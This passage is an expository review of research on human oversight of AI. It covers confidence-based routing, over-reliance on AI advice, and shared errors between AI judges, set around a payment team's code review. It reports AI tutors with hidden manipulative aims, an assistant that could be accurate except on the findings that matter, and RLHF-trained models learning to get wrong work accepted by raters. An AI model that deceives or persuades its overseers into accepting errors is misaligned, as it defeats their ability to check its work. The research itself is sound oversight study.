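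More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for other factors. A second AI may therefore add less as both models improve. People don't learn a task from the same data and by the same methods as the models, so they would plausibly make different mistakes, though the study did not include people.

On the household-robot tasks with explicit instructions, human committees were more cautious than Sonnet. They refused 48 unsafe instructions that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only two that they accepted. But the humans also refused 15 safe instructions that Sonnet rightly accepted, compared with one safe instruction that only Sonnet refused.

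In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found a different split in conversations where an AI tutor had a hidden aim. People noticed social manipulation, such as steering a student into finding a researcher's email address, while the model noticed technical threats, such as suspicious links.

Some human advantages probably reflect the design of the test more than better judgement. On questions about different cultures, raters had to mark each of four answers true or false, and almost every question had exactly one true answer. When Sonnet marked several as true, the humans were right in 96 of the disagreements and Sonnet in 23. The humans may have done better because they expected one true answer per question.

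### Routing by confidence

The usual sign of who is right is confidence. Routing by confidence works like this:

1. The AI answers each item and gives a confidence score. It can state one directly, or researchers can have it answer several times and count how often it agrees with itself.
2. A person answers the same item and rates their own confidence.
3. Researchers calibrate the scores using items with known answers. If the AI is right on only 70% of the items where it reports 90% confidence, they change those scores to 70%.
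4. A rule picks the answer. It might choose the more confident source, or choose the human whenever the AI's confidence falls below a threshold.
5. Researchers test the rule on items they did not use for calibration.

If an AI approves a change with a calibrated score of 60% and a reviewer rejects it with a score of 75%, the first rule rejects the change. That rule saves no reviewing time because a person must judge every item, while the threshold rule needs people only where the AI is unsure.

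Both rules need confidence scores that tend to be higher for right verdicts than for wrong ones, and calibration alone doesn't guarantee this. Suppose an AI judges 100 code changes, gets 70 right, and reports 70% confidence every time. Its scores are perfectly calibrated, but the router can't use them to pick out the 30 wrong verdicts. Another AI, also right 70 times, might report 96% confidence on half of the changes and 44% on the other half, and be right on 48 and 22 of them respectively. Its scores are equally well calibrated, and the router can use them to find most of the mistakes, because 28 of the 30 are in the low-confidence half.

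Researchers call this second property discrimination. A common measure of it is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless score has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1. In Shi and colleagues' study, the AUROC was 0.73 for Sonnet's stated confidence, 0.68 for Gemini's, and 0.64 for agreement within the human committee.

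The scores were much worse on deception. Xu and colleagues tried 39 ways of measuring or adjusting the confidence of OpenAI's GPT-5 mini on three sets of possibly deceptive conversations, and all scored about 0.5. The model often gave wrong answers with high confidence. Recalibration can't fix this, because it changes what the confidence scores mean without adding information about which answers are wrong.

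A router also has to account for where the person is likely to be wrong, because the person and the AI may fail on the same questions. When Sonnet gave inconsistent answers to the same cultural question asked repeatedly, the human committee was usually the better choice, but on a set of reasoning puzzles, Sonnet was the better choice even when its answers were inconsistent.

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, study fixed rules that turn several judges' calibrated probabilities into a yes-or-no answer. They prove that any such rule does worse than the least accurate judge in some situations, unless it essentially always follows the same judge.

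A judge's confidence can be accurate on average but inaccurate in the cases where someone disagrees. Suppose an AI is 95% confident about each of 100 changes and is right on 95. A reviewer disagrees with it on eight, including all five of its mistakes. The AI is right on only three of those eight, or about 38%, despite its 95% confidence. If a different reviewer disagreed on eight changes, the AI might be right on all of them. The router cannot distinguish these situations from the confidence scores alone.

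The theorem has one exception. If a well-calibrated judge is completely certain, following that judge is always safe. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest giving one party the decision and letting the other override only obvious mistakes. A reviewer who has run an order and seen the refund come out a penny too high is close to that certainty, but one who merely feels confident is not. The other way to get around the theorem is to collect data on how the two judges do together. For the payment team, that would mean recording the reviewer's verdict, the AI's verdict and whether the change later proved faulty.

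### What the routers gained

Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence score, calibration method and human-AI pairing. For each combination, they used the result from the routing rule that did best on the test items, which biases the comparison in favor of routing. The average result was still 0.3 points below that of the human or the AI alone, whichever was better.

The results are slightly better when pooled over all the test items. Sonnet alone scored 67.0%, and routing between Sonnet and unassisted committees scored about 67.9%, a statistically significant gain. The average of −0.3 comes from a harder comparison, which compares each router with whichever source was better on that dataset, sometimes the humans. A perfect router would have scored 79.1%, so the pooled gain is only about 7% of the possible gain.

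Some routers hardly used people. One rule always picked Gemini and so missed all 418 corrections the humans could have made. Others failed because the AI was consistently wrong. On unsafe household tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer every time on 39 items that the humans got right, and the rule broke ties in the AI's favour. Shi and colleagues also trained routers on the internal activity of a small open model, but none consistently beat the better source.

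Routing by the content of the question did no better. The researchers gave a language model written rules, such as sending cases of social manipulation to people, based on the patterns Xu and colleagues had found. This routing scored about one point below the AI alone, a difference that could be chance. People's strengths in one collection of tasks did not carry over to the next.

Xu and colleagues' own routing experiment offered less room for improvement over the model alone. They collected 1,886 items from nine sources but dropped one source from the routing test because GPT-5 mini was right on 98.3% of it. On the rest, the model scored 68.9% and human committees 49.9%, and the humans were right where the model was wrong on only 8.9% of items. The best routers reached 69.3%. That gain of 0.4 points is about four questions out of 952, and the researchers estimate that their study had only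 about a 5% chance of detecting an effect that small. An earlier fact-checking study, which they used to plan theirs, found a gain of 1.6 points on a single kind of task.

The raters in both studies were members of the public with some experience of evaluating AI, and neither study used the strongest models of late 2026. Experts would probably correct more of an AI's mistakes, though any rater would have fewer to correct if the AI were stronger.

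### When people see the AI's answer

The overseer can look at the AI's suggestions and then decide, instead of choosing between separate answers. Shi and colleagues tested two ways of doing this. In one, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers in random order, gave a short reason for each, and did not show its confidence. In the other, Gemini split the question into parts, filled in the answers it was confident about, and left the rest to the rater.

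Overall accuracy barely moved. It went from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with Sonnet's suggestions and 64.5% with Gemini's subtasks. But this small change hid two larger ones:

| Human accuracy | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Where Sonnet was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Where Gemini was wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

On the items that the models got right, people improved by 7.3 points with Sonnet's help and 11.5 with Gemini's, so their answers became more like the AI's. With Sonnet's suggestions, the share of items that people got right and the AI got wrong fell from 12.7% to about 7.1%. Even a perfect router, which picks the correct answer whenever either the person or the AI has it, would therefore score about 72.4% instead of 78.0%.

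In one item, a trading agent had bought shares after tips from an insider, and its report to its manager mentioned the tips. The correct answer was that the report was not deceptive, and all three unassisted raters said so. Sonnet suggested both answers, with a reason for each, but all three raters who saw its suggestions called the report deceptive. They were also less confident than the unassisted raters, so they seem to have followed the suggestion that it was deceptive without being convinced by it.

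Offering alternatives did not prevent this. On the deception dataset that included this report, Sonnet's top answer was sometimes wrong while another answer on its list was right. In those cases, raters who chose from the list picked the right answer only 11% of the time, even though they could not see which answer was Sonnet's top one. Gemini's subtasks often left people little to do. On the cultural questions, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the parts.

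Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational. They collected judgements with and without help in separate studies, and their records do not show that they assigned raters at random, so the groups may have differed in ways that affected the results. But a generally weaker group would probably do worse on every kind of item, and the raters with help did better where the AI was right. Copying the AI explains that pattern more easily than a difference in general ability does.

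The size of the effect is also less certain because "where Sonnet was wrong" refers to Sonnet's separate answer to the question, which was not always the advice that raters saw. On one set of factual questions, the model could search the web when it answered alone but not when it was helping, and human accuracy fell by 26.3 points with its suggestions. But on questions about bias and fairness, both methods raised accuracy by more than 30 points.

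Xu and colleagues found a milder version of the same problem. They offered help only on items where GPT-5 mini was least confident, and used 122 of these for testing. Showing people the model's two most likely answers raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's own 37.7%. People improved by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be chance.

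Unlike in Shi and colleagues' study, human accuracy on the items the model got wrong did not fall here. One possible reason is that these items were very hard. Unaided people answered only 19% of them correctly, so they had few correct answers to give up.

Xu and colleagues also had the model divide each question into parts. People answered the parts it was unsure of, and the model combined everything into a final answer. On questions about long stories, accuracy rose from 37.5% for people alone to 62.5% with this method. The model alone also scored 62.5%, and in the combined method it had passed almost none of the parts to people. This gain seems to have come from replacing human work with the model's.

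Every final answer on the deception items was wrong, though there were only 17 of them. One conversation illustrates why. An AI tutor was trying to get a user to click a malicious link while giving gardening advice. The model divided the conversation into ten questions about topics such as weeds and keeping cats away. None was about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, which was the overseer's original question. A payment team that lets an assistant divide up a review should therefore check the list of parts before the answers.

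### If the AI is better on every item

Adding a human reviewer can improve accuracy by at most the AI's error rate. If an AI judges 99% of code changes correctly, even a perfect reviewer can add only one percentage point. If AI systems keep improving, there may eventually be no kind of change that the reviewer judges better than the AI.

In the extreme case, the reviewer is right only where the AI is also right. Even a perfect router then scores the same as the AI alone, so the opportunity for complementarity in judgement is zero. Overruling the AI can't improve the result and can make it worse.

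Suppose the AI has a 95% chance of being right on every change, the reviewer has an 80% chance, and their mistakes are independent. Out of 100 changes, on average, both would be right on 76, only the AI on 19, only the reviewer on four, and neither on one. A perfect router would score 99%, but no real router could approach that by looking at the change, because the AI is more likely to be right on every change. Even when the two disagree, the AI is right in 19 cases out of 23.

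But the disagreements are still useful, because they include four of the AI's five mistakes. Among the 77 changes on which the two agree, only one verdict is wrong. If the company has a slower but more reliable way to check a change, such as having several engineers spend a day on it, it can use that method on the 23 disputed changes instead of all 100. The reviewer therefore improves the company's decisions despite being no better than the AI at judging any one change. This works only if the reviewer decides before seeing the AI's verdict, or at least without copying it.

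A second AI could also flag possible mistakes by disagreeing with the first. If it were also right 95% of the time and its mistakes were independent of the first AI's, it would catch nearly all five of the first AI's mistakes and disagree with it fewer than ten times. But if it repeated three of the five mistakes, it would catch only two, and the human, though less accurate, would be better at flagging mistakes. Whether the person is the better check therefore depends on how much the two AIs' mistakes overlap, which the team would have to measure.

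Someone has to know the right answers to measure that, or even to find out whether the AI is better on every item. The team can get the right answers for refund calculations by running orders. It has no such answers for whether to hold suspicious refunds for a week, and there it is unclear what being better on every item would mean.

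## What kind of help people use well

People in Shi and colleagues' study abandoned many of their own correct answers when a model helped them. So an assistant's usefulness depends partly on which parts of its analysis the overseer sees, and when.

Appropriate reliance means accepting an assistant's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. For a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to accept a code change, there are four possible outcomes:

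| | Reviewer accepts the advice | Reviewer rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Correct decision | Wrong decision (under-reliance) |
| Advice is wrong | Wrong decision (over-reliance) | Correct decision |

Average accuracy counts accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice together, which hides large differences between reviewers. Suppose an assistant gives the right advice on 80 of 100 changes. A reviewer who accepts all of it makes 80 correct decisions. A more sceptical reviewer might also make 80, by accepting 65 of the 80 right recommendations and rejecting 15 of the 20 wrong ones. The trusting reviewer corrects none of the assistant's mistakes, while the sceptical one catches three quarters of them but makes 15 new ones. If an update left the assistant right only half the time and neither reviewer changed their habits, the trusting reviewer's accuracy would fall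 to 50% and the sceptical one's only to about 78%.

A reviewer who makes a mistake after getting wrong advice might have made the same mistake alone. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts over-reliance only when people given wrong advice do worse than unaided people do on the same items.

### Checking facts with a search assistant

The Google DeepMind researchers asked people to judge whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate. The 1,918 sentences came from its answers to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers had judged each sentence, and the researchers treated the majority verdict as correct.

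Jain and colleagues also trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro to judge whether sentences are accurate. The model splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web for each, picks out quotations, explains whether they support the claim, and gives a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence, discarded the runs that broke the required format (about a third), and used the most common verdict among the rest. The AI's confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave that verdict. If 20 of 33 remaining runs judged a sentence accurate, the verdict would be "accurate" with 61% confidence.

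The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Individual members of the public were right on 75.1%, and a majority vote among several of them was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI scored only 60.5% and the human majority scored 71.3%. Using the human verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

Xu and colleagues used this gain of 1.6 points to plan their study. Jain and colleagues' confidence score was informative on their task, but they chose the 62% threshold because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain would probably be somewhat smaller on new ones.

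### Ten ways to show the same analysis

Next, Jain and colleagues tested whether the AI could help people with the sentences it was unsure about. This is a hard test, because people already judged those sentences better than the AI did. The researchers divided raters into ten groups, averaging 72 people each. One group worked without help, and each of the others saw a different selection from the AI's analysis.

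In an example from the study, the AI checks whether strawberries provide a significant share of a day's vitamin C. It finds one page that puts an adult's daily need at 40 mg and another that lists 58.8 mg in 100 g of strawberries. A rater who sees only the evidence gets those two quotations and has to compare the numbers. A rater who sees everything also gets the AI's comparison, the verdict "accurate" and a confidence of 95%.

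The table compares each display with no help, on the 280 low-confidence sentences. "No clear change" means that the difference was not statistically significant.

| What raters saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% correct | 61.5% correct |
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quoted evidence | Better (79.3%) | No clear change (64.0%) |
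| Evidence and reasoning, with or without confidence | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict only | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | Better (86%) | Worse |
| All of these and confidence | Better (84%) | Worse |
| Two opposing analyses (debate) | No clear change | No clear change |

The fuller displays persuaded people most, whether or not the AI was right. Raters shown evidence, reasoning and verdicts scored 69.8% overall, barely above the 67.3% of people without help. That average implies they were right only about 45% of the time when the AI was wrong, some 16 points worse than people working alone. Every display warned that the information could be misleading, but that wasn't enough to prevent this.

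Search results with quoted evidence raised overall accuracy to 73.3%, the only significant improvement. One likely reason is that the AI can reach a wrong verdict from sound evidence. If it finds the right two numbers but compares them incorrectly, a rater who sees only the numbers can still get the comparison right. A program had also checked that each quotation matched the search results word for word, so raters didn't have to trust the AI's account of what a page contained.

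Evidence differs less clearly from the other displays than it seems to. Reasoning without verdicts, and a verdict alone, also helped when the AI was right, and the harm they did when it was wrong fell just short of significance in at least one case. Evidence did significantly better overall than debate and a verdict with confidence, but not significantly better than the remaining displays. If the researchers had tested only one display, a gain as large as the one from evidence would arise by chance about one time in 43. They tested nine, which makes it more likely that at least one would show such a gain by chance.

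Debate neither helped nor harmed raters, perhaps because they ignored it. It gave them twice as much text as the next longest display, and nobody had trained the model to argue for both sides. The result is therefore stronger evidence against showing people two long analyses at once than against the debates in which Rahman and colleagues and Carro and colleagues found gains.

All the displays slowed raters down. Search results alone slowed them most, and raters also took much longer with evidence than without help. Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay for scoring at least 80%. When the AI was wrong, those who saw its reasoning and verdicts still did worse than raters with the same bonus but no help.

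### When the raters had more practice

To see what evidence could add to routing, Jain and colleagues repeated the evidence display with more raters and took majority votes. When they used those votes for the 280 sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest, accuracy reached 91.3%. The combination made about 167 mistakes on the whole set, compared with about 236 for the AI alone, and people judged only 15% of the sentences.

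Some of the improvement from 89.3% to 91.3% probably came from practice. The 89.3% figure is based on votes from the first round, while the evidence round was open to everyone who had taken part since. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that this may have raised the score.

Their last round supports that explanation. By then, unaided individuals scored 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1%. Routing reached 90.3% with their majority votes and 90.5% with people who saw evidence, which was no real improvement. Fewer people voted on each sentence in this round, so the figures are not directly comparable with the 91.3%, but they suggest practice could account for about half of the earlier gain.

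The fullest display, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence, now did harm on average, lowering individual accuracy on the low-confidence sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Practised raters made more correct judgements of their own that the display could lead them to change, and the AI had not improved. An experienced payments engineer is probably more like these raters than like the beginners who gained from the evidence.

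Still, a rater can check a fact with a few searches, while a reviewer might need an afternoon to trace how a refund moves through 3,000 lines of code. Evidence could save that reviewer time even if it didn't make the verdict more accurate. The fact-checking experiments don't establish whether it would, because the raters were quicker without help.

### Confidence that grows with research

Evidence helps only if people let it change their minds. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. *Confirmation bias* describes two experiments in which people had to decide whether to believe an AI that they knew was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

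In one experiment, 192 people each answered four two-option questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They gave a first answer, talked to an early ChatGPT model and then answered again. Half also read the model's arguments for both options before the conversation. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's direct answer was right for exactly three of each person's four questions.

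Accuracy rose from about 55% before the conversation to 71% after it, but people would have scored 75% by accepting the model's direct answers. Reading both arguments did not significantly change overall accuracy. It did make people more accurate when the model was wrong, though the researchers had not planned that comparison.

In 72 cases, people reached the right answer even though the model's direct answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the model had changed its answer during the conversation and argued for the right one. In 40, people had caught the model in contradictions or pieced the answer together from several replies. Catching contradictions is a skill, but a model that is good at deceiving people may not contradict itself.

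The other experiment gave people more time and access to the web. The researchers hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 similar questions each over several weeks, at $17.50 a question. For every question, participants estimated the probability of each option, read GPT-4's answer and argument, and revised their estimates. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes without AI and gave final estimates. Half also received a list of questions that GPT-4 suggested they look into.

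Overall, people who had the list of suggested questions were right 73% of the time and people without it 74%, which was not a significant difference. In the first of two waves of participants, those with the list did slightly but significantly worse. Experts had judged only about 40% of the questions likely to help, so the study tested mediocre guidance.

On average, research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. A $15 bonus per correct answer, offered in the second wave, did not prevent this. *Confirmation bias* suggests that people grew more confident in the whole answer whenever they found support for any of its claims. One sample question asks for a Lojban translation of a sentence about crying at a funeral. Confirming that GPT-4 translated "at the funeral" correctly does little to show which option is right, because both options begin with the same words.

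Besides confirmation bias, another possible explanation is that GPT-4 was wrong on questions where the easiest web pages to find are misleading. Those pages could have misled people even if they had never seen its answer. Only ten people, recruited separately, researched the questions without seeing GPT-4's answers. They averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else, but two of them did better than all 106 people in the main experiment. The group is too small to show how much harm GPT-4's answers did.

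### Comparing help with simple deference

*Confirmation bias* also offers a less flattering explanation of the gain that Bowman and colleagues found on MMLU's exam questions. People may have answered from their own knowledge when they could and otherwise accepted what the model told them. This fits the finding that people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. But harder questions would also lead to longer conversations, so the pattern doesn't prove the explanation.

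A rough calculation shows that the strategy could produce the whole gain. The people scored 57% alone, which is what they would get by knowing 43% of the answers and guessing among four options on the rest. Suppose they kept the answers they knew and otherwise copied the model, which was right 57% of the time. If the model did equally well on the questions they didn't know, they would score

43% + (57% × 57%) ≈ 75%,

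which is the score they achieved with the model. Nobody would have had to catch a single mistake. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the same strategy would score about 97%, and the advantage would vanish if the model already knew everything the people did.

For this reason, *Confirmation bias* proposes testing whether an oversight method beats simply deferring to the model. Most consultancy experiments are an easier test because a judge who always believes the consultant scores only 50%, so a method can look good just by making people more suspicious. In open consultancy, the harder comparison, the AI argues for the answer it considers right. *Confirmation bias* also proposes tests with harder questions and with judges who start out believing the wrong answer.

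In Jain and colleagues' study, routing passes this test because it beat the AI alone in every round. The evidence display contributed less, since routing passed without it. The failures in *Confirmation bias* involved two simple kinds of help on two-option questions, and the paper acknowledges that they reveal little about whether scalable oversight can work in general.

Beating deference on average is a good standard when all mistakes are equally bad. For payment software, accepting a faulty change can cost far more than delaying a sound one. The sceptical reviewer in the earlier example only tied with deference, but caught 15 mistakes that a trusting reviewer would have let through. A company might reasonably accept 15 unnecessary delays to catch those mistakes.

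### Deciding before seeing the answer

If seeing the AI's answer distorts a person's judgement, the obvious remedy is to have the person judge first. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and two other cognitive forcing functions, which are features that interrupt quick decisions and make people think.

In the experiment, 199 participants looked at photographs of meals. They had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested replacements. On a quarter of the meals, it failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. Participants could catch this mistake by comparing the list with the photograph.

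Some participants saw the AI's suggestions and explanations immediately, in some cases with a note when the AI was uncertain. Others used one of the forcing designs. They either decided before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then change their decision, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked a button.

| Share who picked the right ingredient to remove | All meals | Meals where the AI was wrong |
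|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| AI suggestion shown immediately | 56% | 8% |
| Forcing designs | 57% | 27% |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance, but much of it remained. When the AI was wrong, people followed it 48% of the time, down from 64%, and still did much worse than people who had no AI. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the results don't show that deciding first works better than the other two.

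People did 19 points better on the meals the AI got wrong, but their overall accuracy barely changed. Judging from the averages, they did roughly five points worse when the AI was right. So the designs seem to have reduced over-reliance somewhat but increased under-reliance, which would suit a task where following bad advice is a worse mistake than rejecting good advice.

People also found the forcing designs more complex. Across the experiment, those who liked and trusted a system more tended to do worse when its suggestions were wrong. A team that chooses its review tool based on engineers' preferences could therefore choose the one that misleads them most.

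The benefits also varied between people. Buçinca and colleagues measured need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys demanding thought. When the AI was wrong, people with high and low scores both became better at spotting the ingredient to remove, but only those with high scores became significantly better at the whole task, which included choosing the best replacement.

A first judgement gives little protection to people who have no idea of the answer. Participants in the freelancers' experiment gave an estimate before they saw GPT-4's answer, and still became more confident in that answer when it was wrong. Their first estimates were on average only slightly better than even odds, so they had almost no opinion of their own. In the meal experiment, by contrast, people without AI picked the right ingredient from a list of around ten about half the time, far better than guessing.

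Code review has a further difficulty, because even when the assistant's verdict is hidden, the reviewer still knows that the agent submitted the change as finished work. *Confirmation bias* raises the same concern about judging whether a model is telling the truth when it claims to be safe. The person judging knows the model's answer from the start and may be inclined to believe it because the model is usually right about other things.

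### A critic for blood-bank technologists

A computer can also leave the work to a person and comment only when something seems wrong. Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995), in *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, tested this kind of system, called a critic, with medical technologists identifying antibodies in patients' blood. Across four cases, the technologists with the critic misdiagnosed significantly less often than a group without computer support.

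That comparison shows that the critic was better than no help, but not that it was better than other kinds of help. *Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, online edition 2020) describes a pilot study from the same line of research that compared two roles for the computer. In the first, the computer completed parts of the analysis whenever a technologist asked it to. In the second, technologists did the whole analysis themselves while the computer monitored and criticised their work. The first role led to 29% more errors.

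The "brittleness" in the title refers to the way expert systems work well on the cases their designers foresaw and fail on others. A technologist who has already done the analysis can more easily notice such a failure, because they can weigh the computer's comment against their own reasoning. This is close to the kind of help Woods wanted. The 29% is a rough figure because the pilot involved only 32 technologists, and these older expert systems could do far less than current models.

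The critic saves no work, because the payment reviewer would have to read all 3,000 lines before the assistant commented. At the rate assumed earlier, that would take ten hours. Reading the code first is reasonable for the forty lines that calculate refunds but impossible for every change the agents submit. Doing some of the work unaided may also help reviewers keep their skills, though a single experiment can't show what happens over months of practice.

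### Choosing help for the payment team

The team should have the assistant show its evidence before its conclusion. For a suspected refund bug, the assistant would show the relevant lines, the test order and the amount that order produced, and make its verdict available afterwards. The main support for this rule is Jain and colleagues' evidence display, which stopped helping once raters had practised. The assistant can also choose which evidence to show, so the reviewer should run at least one test order that the assistant did not suggest.

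Reviewers who know the code well should commit to a judgement before opening the assistant's report. Reading everything first would take too long, but they could spend ten minutes writing down which files the change ought to touch and how it is most likely to go wrong, then compare their list with the assistant's. Buçinca and colleagues' results make this plausible, but none of these studies tested such a short version. The team should expect engineers to dislike this exercise and to reject some of the assistant's good advice, and it will do little for someone new to payments.

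The reviewer should analyse the few parts where a mistake would do the most harm, and the assistant should criticise that analysis. The blood-bank studies support this arrangement for trained people on cases small enough to work through in full. For the other parts, the team has to accept that the assistant does most of the analysis. The team shouldn't count on warning labels or bonuses to prevent over-reliance, since neither did so in the experiments that tried them.

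Before adopting any of these designs, the team should measure how often reviewers decide correctly when the advice is right and when it is wrong, and compare their overall accuracy with that of accepting every recommendation. This requires a large trial. If the assistant is right on 90% of changes, a trial with 100 changes includes only ten pieces of wrong advice, too few to distinguish a reviewer who catches a third of them from one who catches half. The team could add changes where it knows the assistant is wrong, but adding too many will teach reviewers to distrust an assistant that is usually right.

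The team should repeat the measurement when it changes the assistant or when its reviewers have gained experience. Jain and colleagues used the same assistant throughout, yet the display that showed everything went from making no clear difference on average to doing harm.

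## Whether the assistant itself can be trusted

A negotiator who speaks only English is buying a factory abroad, and the seller has supplied the interpreter. When the seller says the roof will need replacing in two years, the interpreter tells the negotiator that it is good for at least two years.

The interpreter may have misheard. They may have learned the phrase wrongly from a textbook that everyone at their school used. Or they may have understood the seller correctly and want the sale to go through.

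Suppose the negotiator hires a second interpreter. An interpreter from a different school would probably notice the mistake whatever its cause. One from the same school would catch a mishearing or a deliberate mistranslation but would repeat the textbook's error, and the negotiator would take the two interpreters' agreement as confirmation. A recording could expose any of these mistakes if an independent translator checked the right sentence, but the negotiator has no particular reason to pick the one about the roof.

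An AI assistant can be incompetent, share errors with the system it reviews, or have misaligned aims. Its aims are misaligned if training has led it to pursue something other than accurate help, such as the reviewer's approval, even if it isn't plotting anything.

Testing the assistant with planted faults would show whether it is incompetent, but not necessarily whether it shares the agent's errors. An assistant with misaligned aims might also pass this test, because it could be accurate about everything except the few findings that matter most.

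### Measuring shared errors

Two accurate models agree most of the time even if their errors are unrelated, so agreement alone doesn't show that they share errors. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure called error consistency, which corrects for this. If the two models' accuracies are *a*₁ and *a*₂, they should by chance both be right or both be wrong on a share of items equal to

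*c*(expected) = *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂).

Error consistency is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could be:

*k* = (*c*(observed) − *c*(expected)) ÷ (1 − *c*(expected)).

It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the models are right and wrong on exactly the same items.

Suppose the payment team asks its coding agent and its assistant the same 100 yes-or-no questions about how the refund code behaves, and each gets 90 right.

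| Number of questions | Unrelated errors | Overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81 | 86 |
| Only the agent right | 9 | 4 |
| Only the assistant right | 9 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 1 | 6 |
| Error consistency, *k* | 0 | 0.56 |

The assistant is equally accurate in both columns, but it could correct nine of the agent's ten mistakes when their errors are unrelated and only four when their errors overlap. The share of questions on which the models are both right or both wrong rises only from 82% to 92%, so the overlap might be easy to miss. For two models that are each right 60% of the time, even 82% would suggest overlapping errors, because chance would produce only 52%.

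Goel and colleagues refined error consistency for multiple-choice questions. The original measure treats two models as alike if both are wrong, even when they choose different wrong answers, but the refined version counts different wrong answers as disagreement. The refined version also uses the probability each model gives to each option, so a model that is 51% sure of an answer and one that is 49% sure count as nearly the same.

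### Similar models as judges and supervisors

Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge other models' written answers to 8,707 hard questions, without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. The higher scores were partly deserved, because the models that resembled the judges also tended to be more accurate. But after the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65.

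In one case, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. The judge ranked the two models in the wrong order and greatly overrated both.

A likely reason is that a judge without an answer key relies on the answer it would have given, so it accepts mistakes it would have made. The effect also appeared across model families, so choosing a reviewer from a different company doesn't guarantee an independent opinion.

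Training can also benefit when two models make different errors. In the paper's weak-to-strong experiments, strong models began at 75.1% accuracy on average, and their smaller supervisors scored 79.2% after training on the task. After training on the supervisors' answers, the strong models reached 82.5%. They gained most where their errors differed most from their supervisors' errors.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups of similar accuracy and compared only pairs from different developers. The more accurate the models, the more their errors overlapped, which matches what Kim and colleagues found with a different measure. If the trend continues, the overlap will grow just as people come to depend more on AI reviewers.

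Both studies used multiple-choice questions and models that are now old, and neither shows what causes the overlap. An assistant that can run the code also has information beyond its training, so its errors may differ from the agent's. The payment team can check this by testing candidate assistants on faults the agent has actually made. If one assistant catches 80% of planted faults but 40% of the agent's own, and another catches 70% and 60%, the team should choose the second.

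### How approval can reward persuasive errors

Ordinary training on human ratings can produce misaligned aims, because a model can get higher ratings either by being right more often or by making its wrong answers more convincing.

Suppose raters approve 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, and a model is right half the time. Its approval rate is 65%. If it becomes right 60% of the time, approval rises to 70%. If instead its accuracy stays the same but raters come to approve 60% of its wrong answers, approval rises to 75%. The reward doesn't distinguish between these two changes, so training will favour whichever is easier to achieve. On questions the model can't answer correctly, approval can rise only if raters approve more of its wrong answers.

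Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens without anyone intending it. They trained models to answer questions about QuALITY's stories and to write short programs. People then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program. After training, people approved of the models' work more often, by between 6 and 14 percentage points, but the work was hardly more correct. The share of wrong work that people accepted rose sharply:

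| Wrong work that people accepted | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they weren't putting in less effort. But those programs were harder to read and produced fewer of the errors that people usually look for.

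Many later papers cite this experiment as a natural example of models learning to mislead, but it has serious problems. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined the code and found that the reward model never saw the story. The model being trained saw too little of the story to work out the answer to about 86% of the questions. When they re-ran the training, the model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

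Chandna and colleagues then supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, with no sign that the model was earning reward by misleading. They made these changes in one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the tests with people. When they took the full stories away again, accuracy stayed near chance but the misleading behaviour did not return, so the missing text alone can't explain that behaviour.

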